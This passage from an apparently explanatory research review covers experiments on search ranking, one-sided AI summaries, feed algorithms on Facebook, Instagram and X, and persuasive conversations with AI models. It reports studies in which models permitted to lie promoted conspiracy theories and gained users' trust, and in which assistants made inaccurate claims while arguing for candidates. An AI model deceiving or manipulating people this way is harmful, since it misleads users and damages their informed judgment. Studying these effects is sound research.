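Epstein and Robertson respond to the objection that voters also use rival sources by arguing that a campaign can answer an opponent's advertisement with its own but cannot counter the dominant search engine in the same way. This is a fair point about search, but it does not address television, friends and social media feeds, which still reach voters whatever Google shows them.

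The paper also offers a formula for the largest winning margin that a slanted search engine could overturn:

margin = share of voters online × share of those undecided × manipulation power

With 80% of voters online, 10% of them undecided and a manipulation power of 25%, the margin is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2%. With the Indian figure of 10.6%, it falls to about 0.8%, which would still decide some elections. But the formula assumes that every undecided voter with internet access sees the slanted results and that the shift lasts until polling day. The experiments measured opinions immediately after the search, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect may not last. They expect repeated exposure to strengthen it, and a later paper, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, reports that opinions shift further with each exposure to similarly biased content, but this finding doesn't show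 how long the shifts last.

### Searching to check a false story

Search results can also mislead people when nobody has manipulated the ranking. Media literacy courses often tell people to search online when a story looks doubtful. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested that advice in five experiments and found that searching made people more likely to believe false stories (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*).

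In the first experiment, about 3,000 Americans rated news articles within 48 hours of publication, while six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. The researchers encouraged a random half of the participants to search online before answering. This encouragement raised the share of false or misleading articles' ratings that were "true" from about 30% to 36%, an increase of 5.7 percentage points. The increase was 6.6 points when different people rated articles three to six months after publication, and 6.7 points for articles about Covid-19. It was 10.7 points in the fifth experiment, where the researchers could verify that people had searched.

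That experiment also recorded participants' Google results through a browser extension they had agreed to install. When people searched about a false story, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true stories. Searching clearly raised belief in false stories by 0.29 standard deviations among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites, but had no visible effect (0.01 standard deviations) among those who saw only very reliable ones.

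Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are topics that low-quality sites have covered and reputable ones have not. A false story often contains a phrase that only its promoters use. For example, one article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches containing that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable source, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. When people pasted in a headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.

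The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad results. People who received poor results had typed different queries and tended to have weaker digital skills, so they might have been easier to mislead anyway. Aslett and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the evidence is not causal.

Searching also raised belief in true stories. In the two experiments that compared separate groups, belief in true stories rose by 7.2 and 15 points, somewhat more than belief in false ones. Searching therefore seems to have made people more trusting in general, without making them worse at telling true from false. In the other three experiments, belief in false stories rose more than belief in true ones, but the same people rated a story before and after searching, and no comparison group rated it twice without searching.

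These findings are compatible with the British trial, in which searching left people better informed, because that trial covered topics with plenty of good pages for a search engine to rank. The risk is greatest for new or obscure claims, which are also the ones people most need to check.

### One-sided AI summaries

An AI summary can favour one side even when the links below it are balanced. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results in random order, with four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral.

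About a fifth of participants saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote it from the same twelve results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary added no new information, and people spent about as long on the page with it as without it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of repeating and highlighting one side of a balanced page.

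Compared with no summary, a summary of benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and a summary of harms made them less favourable by 0.27. Each shift was about 0.4 points on the six-point scale. Readers of the same twelve results could therefore differ by about half a standard deviation, on average, depending on which summary they saw.

Effects on people's intentions and policy views were less consistent. Summaries of harms shifted both towards the summary's position (by 0.21 and 0.23 SD), but summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either (0.09 and 0.04 SD). Xu and colleagues tested the two kinds of summary jointly, which is why they report that summaries influenced all three outcomes.

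A summary's position mattered less than whether the page had one. Moving a summary of harms from the middle of the page to the top increased its effect on attitudes by 0.17 SD. For summaries of benefits, the increase was 0.10 SD, which could be due to chance. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views. Summaries of benefits had a larger effect on people who said they knew little about the topic. However, the researchers asked about familiarity after showing the page, so the page may have affected the answers.

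A mock page leaves out much of a real search. Participants had not chosen the question, could not click on any result, and could not look for a familiar source because the links had invented addresses. Half of them finished the whole study in under five minutes, and the researchers did not check whether the shift lasted. Xu and colleagues describe the experiment as a baseline and have since run one with clickable results. The first experiment also had no group with a human-written summary, so the results don't show that AI authorship made any difference. They also aren't an estimate of the effect of Google's own summaries, which Google does not instruct to argue one side.

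### Slant that nobody requested

A model can produce slanted text without being told to. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) separates this unprompted slant from slant that a user asks for. In the study, 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Some read Wikipedia summaries. Others read GPT-4o's default summaries, or versions that the researchers had prompted it to write from a liberal or a conservative perspective. All the summaries were factually accurate.

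Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | 0.13 SD more conservative |

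The default summary had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal one, so a neutral question to an assistant may produce an answer that sways readers somewhat as a partisan text would, without their knowing it. However, the experiment measured these effects relative to Wikipedia, which may have a slant of its own. GPT-4o's account led to more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's did, but the experiment does not show which account was fairer.

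Which requested slant had the larger effect also depends on the baseline. The liberal instruction had twice the effect of the conservative one when measured from Wikipedia, but when measured from GPT-4o's default, the conservative instruction moved opinion by 0.21 points and the liberal one by 0.10. The liberal summaries affected liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, whereas the conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives.

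These differences are small, and the choice of events probably contributed to them. Karell told PsyPost, in Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), that the team had picked events few people know about, and that a famous one such as the September 11 attacks would probably have shown no effect. Search rankings also influence people most when they know little about the topic beforehand. Shu and colleagues tested one model and two events, so newer systems may not show a slant of the same size or direction.

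### Whether a summary makes search more like an assistant

Fewer people go on to read the sources when a search shows an AI summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed browsing records from 900 American adults and linked AI Overviews to fewer clicks and more abandoned sessions. Part of this link may reflect the kinds of question that trigger an overview, since someone who wants a single fact has little reason to click. But a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which they describe in ProMarket, shows that the overviews themselves also reduce clicks. They recruited over 1,000 people to install a browser extension that randomly left AI Overviews in place or removed them for two weeks in early 2026. When an overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%. PPC Land reports that the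 overviews did not improve users' experience of searching.

*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) examined 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and found less variety in AI answers than in traditional results in every category of information. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews are missing from the first page of results, so the summaries do more than condense the links below them.

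Readers as a group can see just as wide a range of material even when each answer is less varied. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses searches by 37,561 readers of The Washington Post. Before launching an AI search feature in 2024, the newspaper randomly showed some of them AI answers above the ordinary results. The study reports that the answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and increased how much news they had in common. All of the articles came from one newspaper, so the experiment is weak evidence about summaries that draw on the open web.

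These studies measure what people click and read, so the evidence that summaries change beliefs still comes from experiments with mock pages and assigned texts. A summary is also a static message until the user asks a follow-up question. The registration for Agarwal and Sen's trial, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, includes a third group that received a more AI-centred "AI mode" interface. The measures it describes are clicks, time on the page and activity on other websites. Asking all three groups what they believed about the topics they had searched for would directly test whether the interfaces affect beliefs differently.

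## Experiments on social media feeds

Most of the search experiments used mock pages, but researchers have altered people's live feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X, often for weeks. The results seem contradictory at first. Removing the ranking algorithm from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds had no detectable effect on their political attitudes, while turning on X's algorithm for people who had not been using it moved their attitudes to the right.

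### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Around the US presidential election of November 2020, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test several changes to the platforms' feeds. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the analysis plan, and Meta could not block publication.

Andrew Guess and colleagues recruited around 40,000 volunteers, ABS-CBN News reported, and gave one group the usual algorithmic feed and another a chronological one. People with the chronological feed spent less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, but also more political and untrustworthy content. They engaged less with political posts, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*,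 but their political knowledge and participation did not change.

The new order also had no detectable effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 0.03 standard deviations.

Another experiment removed reshares (other people's posts that users pass on) from the feeds of a random sample of Facebook users. These users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew slightly less about current events (0.07 standard deviations). Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

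Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether feeds polarize people by showing them mostly content from their own side. For three months, they moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a random half of 23,377 users. The share of content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because much of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning.

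The researchers measured eight outcomes, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all of them.

Nyhan and colleagues offer several explanations. Politics makes up little of what people see on Facebook (a median of 6.9% of views), and minds are hard to change during a bitter election. They also note that, for ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and that increasing it might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them. The experiment could not measure the effects of participants' years of earlier Facebook use, although the results did not vary with how long people had been on the platform.

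### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both directions. In 2023, X users could choose between "For you", the algorithmic feed, and "Following", a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without X's help.

The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. They randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

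This produced two experiments. In the first, about 1,200 people began on the chronological feed, and the team compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed. In the second, about 3,760 people began on the algorithmic feed, and the team compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals where the effect was reliable. In the first four rows, a positive number means a more conservative position.

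| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes on policy and current news | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Criminal investigations into Donald Trump | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| War in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |

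Of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25.2% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to be hostile to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

The overall shift of 0.12 SD is about half what Xu and colleagues produced with a single one-sided AI summary. But they measured attitudes to subjects such as raw milk immediately after people read the summary. The X experiment changed opinions on heavily contested issues during ordinary use, so it is a better comparison for trials that give people an assistant for several weeks.

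The asymmetry between switching on and switching off is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two effects were equal and opposite, they would add up to zero. On the overall index they add up to 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141, and the published P values imply an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24. This direct comparison is needed because a reliable effect in one column and an unreliable one in the other would not by themselves show that the effects differ.

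### How the effect could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts that people choose to follow. They used a browser extension to record the posts that volunteers would see under each setting, and they collected lists of followed accounts from 2,387 participants. The proposed process has four steps:

1. **The algorithm introduces new accounts.** Political activists supplied 27.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while the share from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed, and liberal posts only from 32.0% to 33.0%.
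2. **Users follow some of them.** People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 SD. The algorithm also showed them more liberal activists, but they did not follow more of those.
3. **The new follows change the chronological feed too.** By the end, conservative accounts made up 9 percentage points more of the posts in these people's "Following" feeds than in those of people who had never switched, a rise of 60%.
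4. **Switching the algorithm off does not undo the follows.** People who gave up the algorithm went on following the same kinds of account as people who kept it.

An invented example shows how this could mislead a researcher. Suppose activists write 10% of the posts in a user's chronological feed. The algorithm raises their share to 20%, and the user follows several of them, so switching back to the chronological feed would lower it only to 17%. A researcher who observed only the switch back would see a drop of 3 points and conclude that the algorithm had little effect, even though turning it on had added 10.

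The researchers measured the first three steps directly, though the feed recordings at the end came from only 599 people. The link from follows to opinions is less certain because they randomly assigned feeds, not follows. They therefore cannot tell how much of the opinion shift came from newly followed accounts and how much from posts that the algorithm inserted directly. People whom a feed persuaded last year might stay persuaded without seeing more of the same posts, in which case switching the algorithm off would also appear to have no effect on opinions.

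It is also unclear why only conservative activists gained followers. Attitudes seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a separate study, which found that X's algorithm promotes posts that clash with users' values, particularly for left-leaning users. The researchers suggest this may happen because people reply to posts they dislike. If so, many liberals may see conservative posts because they argue with them, and those posts would be unlikely to persuade them.

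### Whether this explains the Meta results

Most of the people in Meta's 2020 experiments had presumably used its algorithmic feed for years. Replacing that feed with a chronological one therefore tested the same switch as the right-hand column of the X table, and attitudes did not change in either case. The Meta result shows that removing the algorithm for three months did not reverse any measurable effect, but the algorithm could still have had an effect when people first encountered it.

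Experiments in which people are paid to leave a platform offer some support for this argument, because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. However, about half of that effect came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and leaving Facebook would be expected to change the answers to that question. In a later study, leaving Facebook before the 2020 election reduced net votes for Trump, but the effect fell short of the study's preset threshold.

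The argument can explain only part of Meta's null results, because switching on X's algorithm did not change partisanship or affective polarization either. The X experiment therefore gives no reason to think that Meta's experiments came too late to detect an effect on those outcomes. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. That is possible, but a seven-week experiment is too short to confirm it.

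The platforms also differed in how much political content they showed. Nearly half of the posts in the X participants' feeds were political, compared with about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. The two teams defined political content differently, but the gap is so wide that Facebook's algorithm probably had much less political material to promote or demote than X's did.

The Meta studies' attitude measures could also have hidden an effect like the one on X. Nyhan and colleagues scored several attitudes by how closely they matched those of the participant's own political side. If everyone moved slightly to the right, conservatives' scores would rise and liberals' scores would fall, and the two changes would largely cancel out. A direct test would be to switch the algorithm on for new Facebook users, or for people who had spent a long time without it.

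### Limits of the X experiment

The people who showed an effect belonged to the minority who had chosen the chronological feed. They were slightly older than the other participants, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics. But people who want control over their feeds might also react differently to an algorithm, and reweighting by age or education cannot rule that out. The asymmetry could therefore reflect differences between the two groups of users as well as the direction of the switch.

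Several results are also close to the usual significance threshold of P = 0.05, with P values of 0.016 for policy priorities, 0.026 for the Trump investigations and 0.007 for Ukraine. A strict correction for the seven main outcomes would lower the threshold to about 0.007. The overall index (P = 0.004) would still pass, Ukraine would be borderline and the other two would not pass. The evidence for a general conservative shift is therefore stronger than the evidence on any single issue.

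The direction of the shift may be specific to X in 2023. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the platform but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and X has since changed its algorithm. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that ranking by engagement happened to favour conservative content in this setting and could favour other views elsewhere.

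The final survey took place while people were still using their assigned feeds, so nobody knows how long the opinion shift lasted. The direct effect on the whole population would be small. Another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, Belén Laspra, cites a Pew estimate that 21% of American adults use X. Even if all of them had moved by 0.12 SD, the average shift across all adults would be 0.21 × 0.12 ≈ 0.025 SD. The true figure is probably lower, since occasional users see less of the feed and Democrats hardly moved. However, Laspra points out that journalists and politicians use X heavily and can carry what they see there to people who never open it.

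### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between a platform's two settings changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues isolated the effect of one kind of post in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; revised version published in *Science*, 2025). They recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024, all Democrats or Republicans with some politics in their feeds. Each participant installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For you" feed and reordered it within about three seconds.

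A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of them counted as hostile, and these made up about 10.6% of what participants normally saw. After three days without any changes, the researchers ran two parallel experiments for a week. The extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and inserted extra ones that matched the user's own political side in the other. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed.

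Participants then rated the opposing party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Experiment | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | −91% | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) |
| More hostile posts (529 people) | +23% | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that these changes are about as large as three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. Each interval nearly includes zero, but two separate experiments found effects in opposite directions, as predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few probably guessed which answers the researchers wanted.

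The two changes in warmth were similar in size, although the changes in exposure were very different. Relative to the change in exposure, adding hostile posts changed warmth more than four times as much as removing them. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that increasing polarizing content has a larger effect than reducing it, but the intervals are too wide to establish this.

Demoting hostile posts had an effect, even though replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed did not. One likely reason is that the extension demoted hostile posts even from accounts the user already followed, while a chronological feed leaves those posts in place. The extension did not delete anything, as Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, stressed to Northeastern University, so users could still scroll down to the hostile posts.

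The experiment measured feelings towards people and offers no evidence on factual beliefs. Participants reported less anger and sadness while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, but the survey afterwards did not show this difference. That survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so whether the extra warmth lasted is unknown.

### Six months of altered feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether the effects of such changes persist in a larger, longer trial. Between September 2024 and February 2025, 9,386 Americans used a browser extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers randomly assigned them to the platforms' ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that would appeal to both parties. Another added news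 from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings.

Together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Two had clear effects on their own. Adding news reduced polarization by 0.044 SD, and promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced it by 0.042 SD. An effect of 0.027 SD is about the smallest that the Meta experiments could have detected, so this trial does not contradict their null results.

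The new feeds did not improve people's knowledge of the news, even in the group whose feeds included up to 15% added news posts. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly in the groups shown added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

After six months of treatment, Stray and colleagues found an effect about as large as the one Piccardi and colleagues found after one week, so there is no sign that the benefit kept growing. But the two teams changed feeds in different ways, and Stray and colleagues could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Of about 17,000 people who installed the extension, fewer than 4,000 answered the last survey, although dropout did not differ noticeably between the groups.

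### Effects on what people post

None of these experiments could measure how a feed affects the supply of posts. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn from the ranking which messages spread, so the material available to everyone gradually changes.

Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users how individual posts made them feel about each political side. Posts chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm left people with a better view of their own side and a worse view of the other than posts from their chronological feed did. These are immediate reactions, and the researchers caution that lasting effects are uncertain.

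Stray and colleagues expect that their alternative rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write differently. To test this, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities, so that it affects the people who write posts as well as those who read them.

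## How far one persuasive conversation with an assistant moves people

In the experiments on feeds, changing the posts people saw over a period of weeks moved their political attitudes by about a tenth of a standard deviation or not at all. Conversations with assistants have produced larger shifts in a few minutes, but researchers had instructed those assistants to change the participant's mind, which the default products are not instructed to do.

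### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand set the pattern for this research with an experiment that they published in *Science* in September 2024. Their chatbot, DebunkBot, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and tried to talk Americans out of a conspiracy theory they already believed. The procedure had five steps:

1. Participants described the theory and the evidence that convinced them.
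2. They rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
3. The software passed the theory, the rating and the participant's reasons to the model, with instructions to "very effectively persuade" the person to stop believing it.
4. The participant and the model exchanged three rounds of messages.
5. The participant rated the belief again straight afterwards, and once more two months later.

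A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. The researchers needed this group because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nothing has changed their minds.

Among the study's 2,190 participants, those who discussed their conspiracy theory with a chatbot believed it 20% less afterwards, on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months, according to Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*. A 20% drop would take someone from 80 on the belief scale to 64, which is still on the believing side. The Star's *Why AI is better than humans* (2024) reports that more than a quarter became uncertain about their theory, in conversations that averaged less than eight and a half minutes. Most therefore still believed it, though often less firmly. Fact-checkers judged 99% of a sample of the chatbot's arguments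 to be true.

The result has held up in later trials. By November 2026, the AI Trials Observatory, compiled by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg, showed an average reduction of 0.45 SD across nine trials on conspiracy belief. If people's ratings typically spread by 25 points around the average, that is about 11 points out of 100. It is nearly four times the 0.12 SD shift that X's algorithm caused, but this comparison overstates the assistants' advantage. Each conversation focused on the one belief that the researchers then measured, whereas the X study averaged over many political issues that the feed may hardly have mentioned.

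Participants can usually tell what the researchers hope to find, and some may report less confidence in a belief to be polite. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this problem in *Dialogues on Democracy*, a study of 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations in which an AI fact-checked the participant's own claim reduced confidence in it more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The plain statement revealed the researchers' opinion just as clearly, so politeness alone would not explain the difference. Confidence fell most among the people with the strongest beliefs, although they also had the most room to lower it.

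Conversations with an AI model can also spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a model that was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. Average belief rose substantially when the model promoted the theory and fell substantially when it debunked it, and debunking was not consistently more effective than promotion. People whose model promoted the theory rated it as more informative and reported more trust in AI than the other group did. A user's satisfaction is therefore a poor sign that a conversation has left them better informed.

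Some differences favoured accuracy. Arguments against a conspiracy theory produced more very large changes in belief than arguments for it, and a later correction reversed the effect of the arguments for it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one of the models, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try.

### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

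Voters in a national election have heard plenty of arguments about the candidates, so they should be harder to move than believers in an obscure plot, who may never have heard a detailed case against it. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three countries. A few months before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 Americans placed themselves on a 100-point scale between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump and explained their preference in writing. They then spent about six minutes talking with an assistant that had been given their explanation and argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random.

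According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking with a pro-Harris assistant, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump after talking with a pro-Trump one. In Canada and Poland, which both voted in 2025, the shifts averaged about ten points.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows the effects in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

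| Country | Assistant argued for | Effect on the share who would vote for that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

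Each figure compares people whose assistant argued for the candidate with people whose assistant argued for the rival. It therefore combines the effects of both assistants, and a campaign that ran only one should expect a smaller effect. Among Americans who talked with the pro-Harris assistant, the share choosing Harris was 2.1 points higher after the conversation than before. The pro-Trump assistant raised the share choosing Trump by 1.4 points.

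In the United States, supporters who talked with an assistant on their own side also rated their chance of voting about two points higher on a 100-point scale than supporters who talked with one on the other side. The difference was four to five points among those who had not already rated their chance at 100%. In Canada neither side's supporters showed a reliable effect on voting intention, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's did.

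A smaller American study looked at a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. Assistants moved opinions on it by roughly 10 to 14 points, Smithsonian magazine reports. Voters presumably knew far less about the measure than about Trump, and the search experiments also found the largest effects among people who knew little about the candidates.

Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, the assistants that argued for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for the rival. This did not clearly reduce support for those candidates. Poilievre gained at least as much as Carney, and although Trump and Nawrocki gained less than their opponents, the intervals overlap. The results also do not show that false claims helped, because the researchers did not assign some assistants to be more accurate than others. But a voter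 who asked for the best case for each candidate could have received two equally fluent answers, one less accurate than the other.

### Comparison with political advertising

The shifts look more impressive beside those from campaign advertising. Professionally produced video advertisements typically move opinions on policy issues by about 4.5 points, according to researchers cited by Smithsonian magazine, so the assistants in the Massachusetts study moved opinions two to three times as far. However, that comparison is between different participants in separate experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared assistants with campaign advertisements directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*.

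In August 2025, researchers randomly assigned some participants to watch a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fees state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the proposal with one of four assistants, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video. The researchers planned the same comparison for arguments against a $15 minimum wage, but a technical fault left that video blank. They instead used the result for a similar video from one of their earlier studies, both as measured and reweighted to match the new participants. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the side argued for.

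| Issue | Campaign video | Average of four assistants | Assistants' effect relative to the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition | 13.5 | 20.3 | 1.5 times |
| Minimum wage, earlier video result | 9.7 | 13.6 | 1.4 times |
| Minimum wage, same result reweighted | 5.9 | 13.6 | 2.3 times |

The first row is the best evidence because the experiment randomly assigned people to watch the video or talk with an assistant. It also partly addresses the worry about politeness, since people could guess the purpose of a one-sided video as easily as that of a one-sided assistant. The two minimum-wage rows differ only in a statistical adjustment, but it changes the assistants' advantage from 40% to 130%. Claims that AI is several times as persuasive as advertising often rest on comparisons between separate experiments, which can be this sensitive to how the results are adjusted.

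These percentages are not comparable with the points on Lin and colleagues' scale, because Chen and colleagues counted anyone who agreed with the tuition proposal as a supporter. A shift from neutral to mild agreement therefore counts as much as a complete change of mind.

The assistants also had more time to make their case. In a typical conversation, the assistant wrote 614 words, which take two or three minutes to read, while the video lasted at most a minute. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefits of conversation from those of a longer argument. It also used only one video, and another campaign might have made a more persuasive one.

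In November 2025 the team tested newer models on another 6,157 people, and this time the assistant always argued against the participant's view. Across both issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The order was the same on each issue, but only the gap between the top and the bottom is clear. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok was 6 points, about three times its standard error, while its lead over GPT-5 was 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. The models almost never refused to persuade, though in one conversation Claude did and set out both sides instead.

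All the models had more success arguing for the two policies than against them. Chen and colleagues caution that differences between the participants may explain this as much as the models do, because opponents of a policy heard only arguments for it and supporters heard only arguments against it.

The researchers conclude that recent gains in AI capability have made assistants substantially more persuasive. They base this partly on their earlier study, which used the older Claude 3.5 and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The two rounds of the new study add little support for a rising trend. The August assistants moved people an average of about 20 points on tuition and 14 on the minimum wage, and the November assistants moved them about 16 and 14. The rounds are hard to compare because the August participants included people who already agreed with the assistant,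 but the results don't show that each generation of models is more persuasive than the last.

The researchers paid people both to watch the video and to talk with the assistant, but people outside a survey don't have that incentive. Ethan Porter, a political scientist quoted in Smithsonian magazine, expects it to be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". Based on the tuition figures, a video would match the assistants' effect on the whole population if it had one and a half times as many attentive viewers as the assistants had users. Campaigns can buy that extra reach more easily than they can get voters to have a political conversation with an assistant. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have so far not carried over into the real world. Whether they do depends on how people use assistants in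 daily life.

### Warmth towards the other party

An assistant can also play a member of the other party and answer the participant's questions. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of this approach with 3,960 American Democrats and Republicans. In one study, 500 people spent ten minutes asking GPT-4o about environmental policy while it played a typical supporter of the other party. Their warmth towards that party's supporters rose by 4.3 points out of 100.

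That figure is a before-and-after change with no control group. The controlled studies are better evidence, and they found larger effects. Democrats who talked with a "Republican" assistant rated Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 both for those who debated cats versus dogs with an assistant and for those who played Space Invaders. In a larger study of 1,104 Democrats, five minutes of conversation produced a gap of 9.8 points. By comparison, seeing far fewer hostile posts on X for a week raised warmth by 2.1 points in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment.

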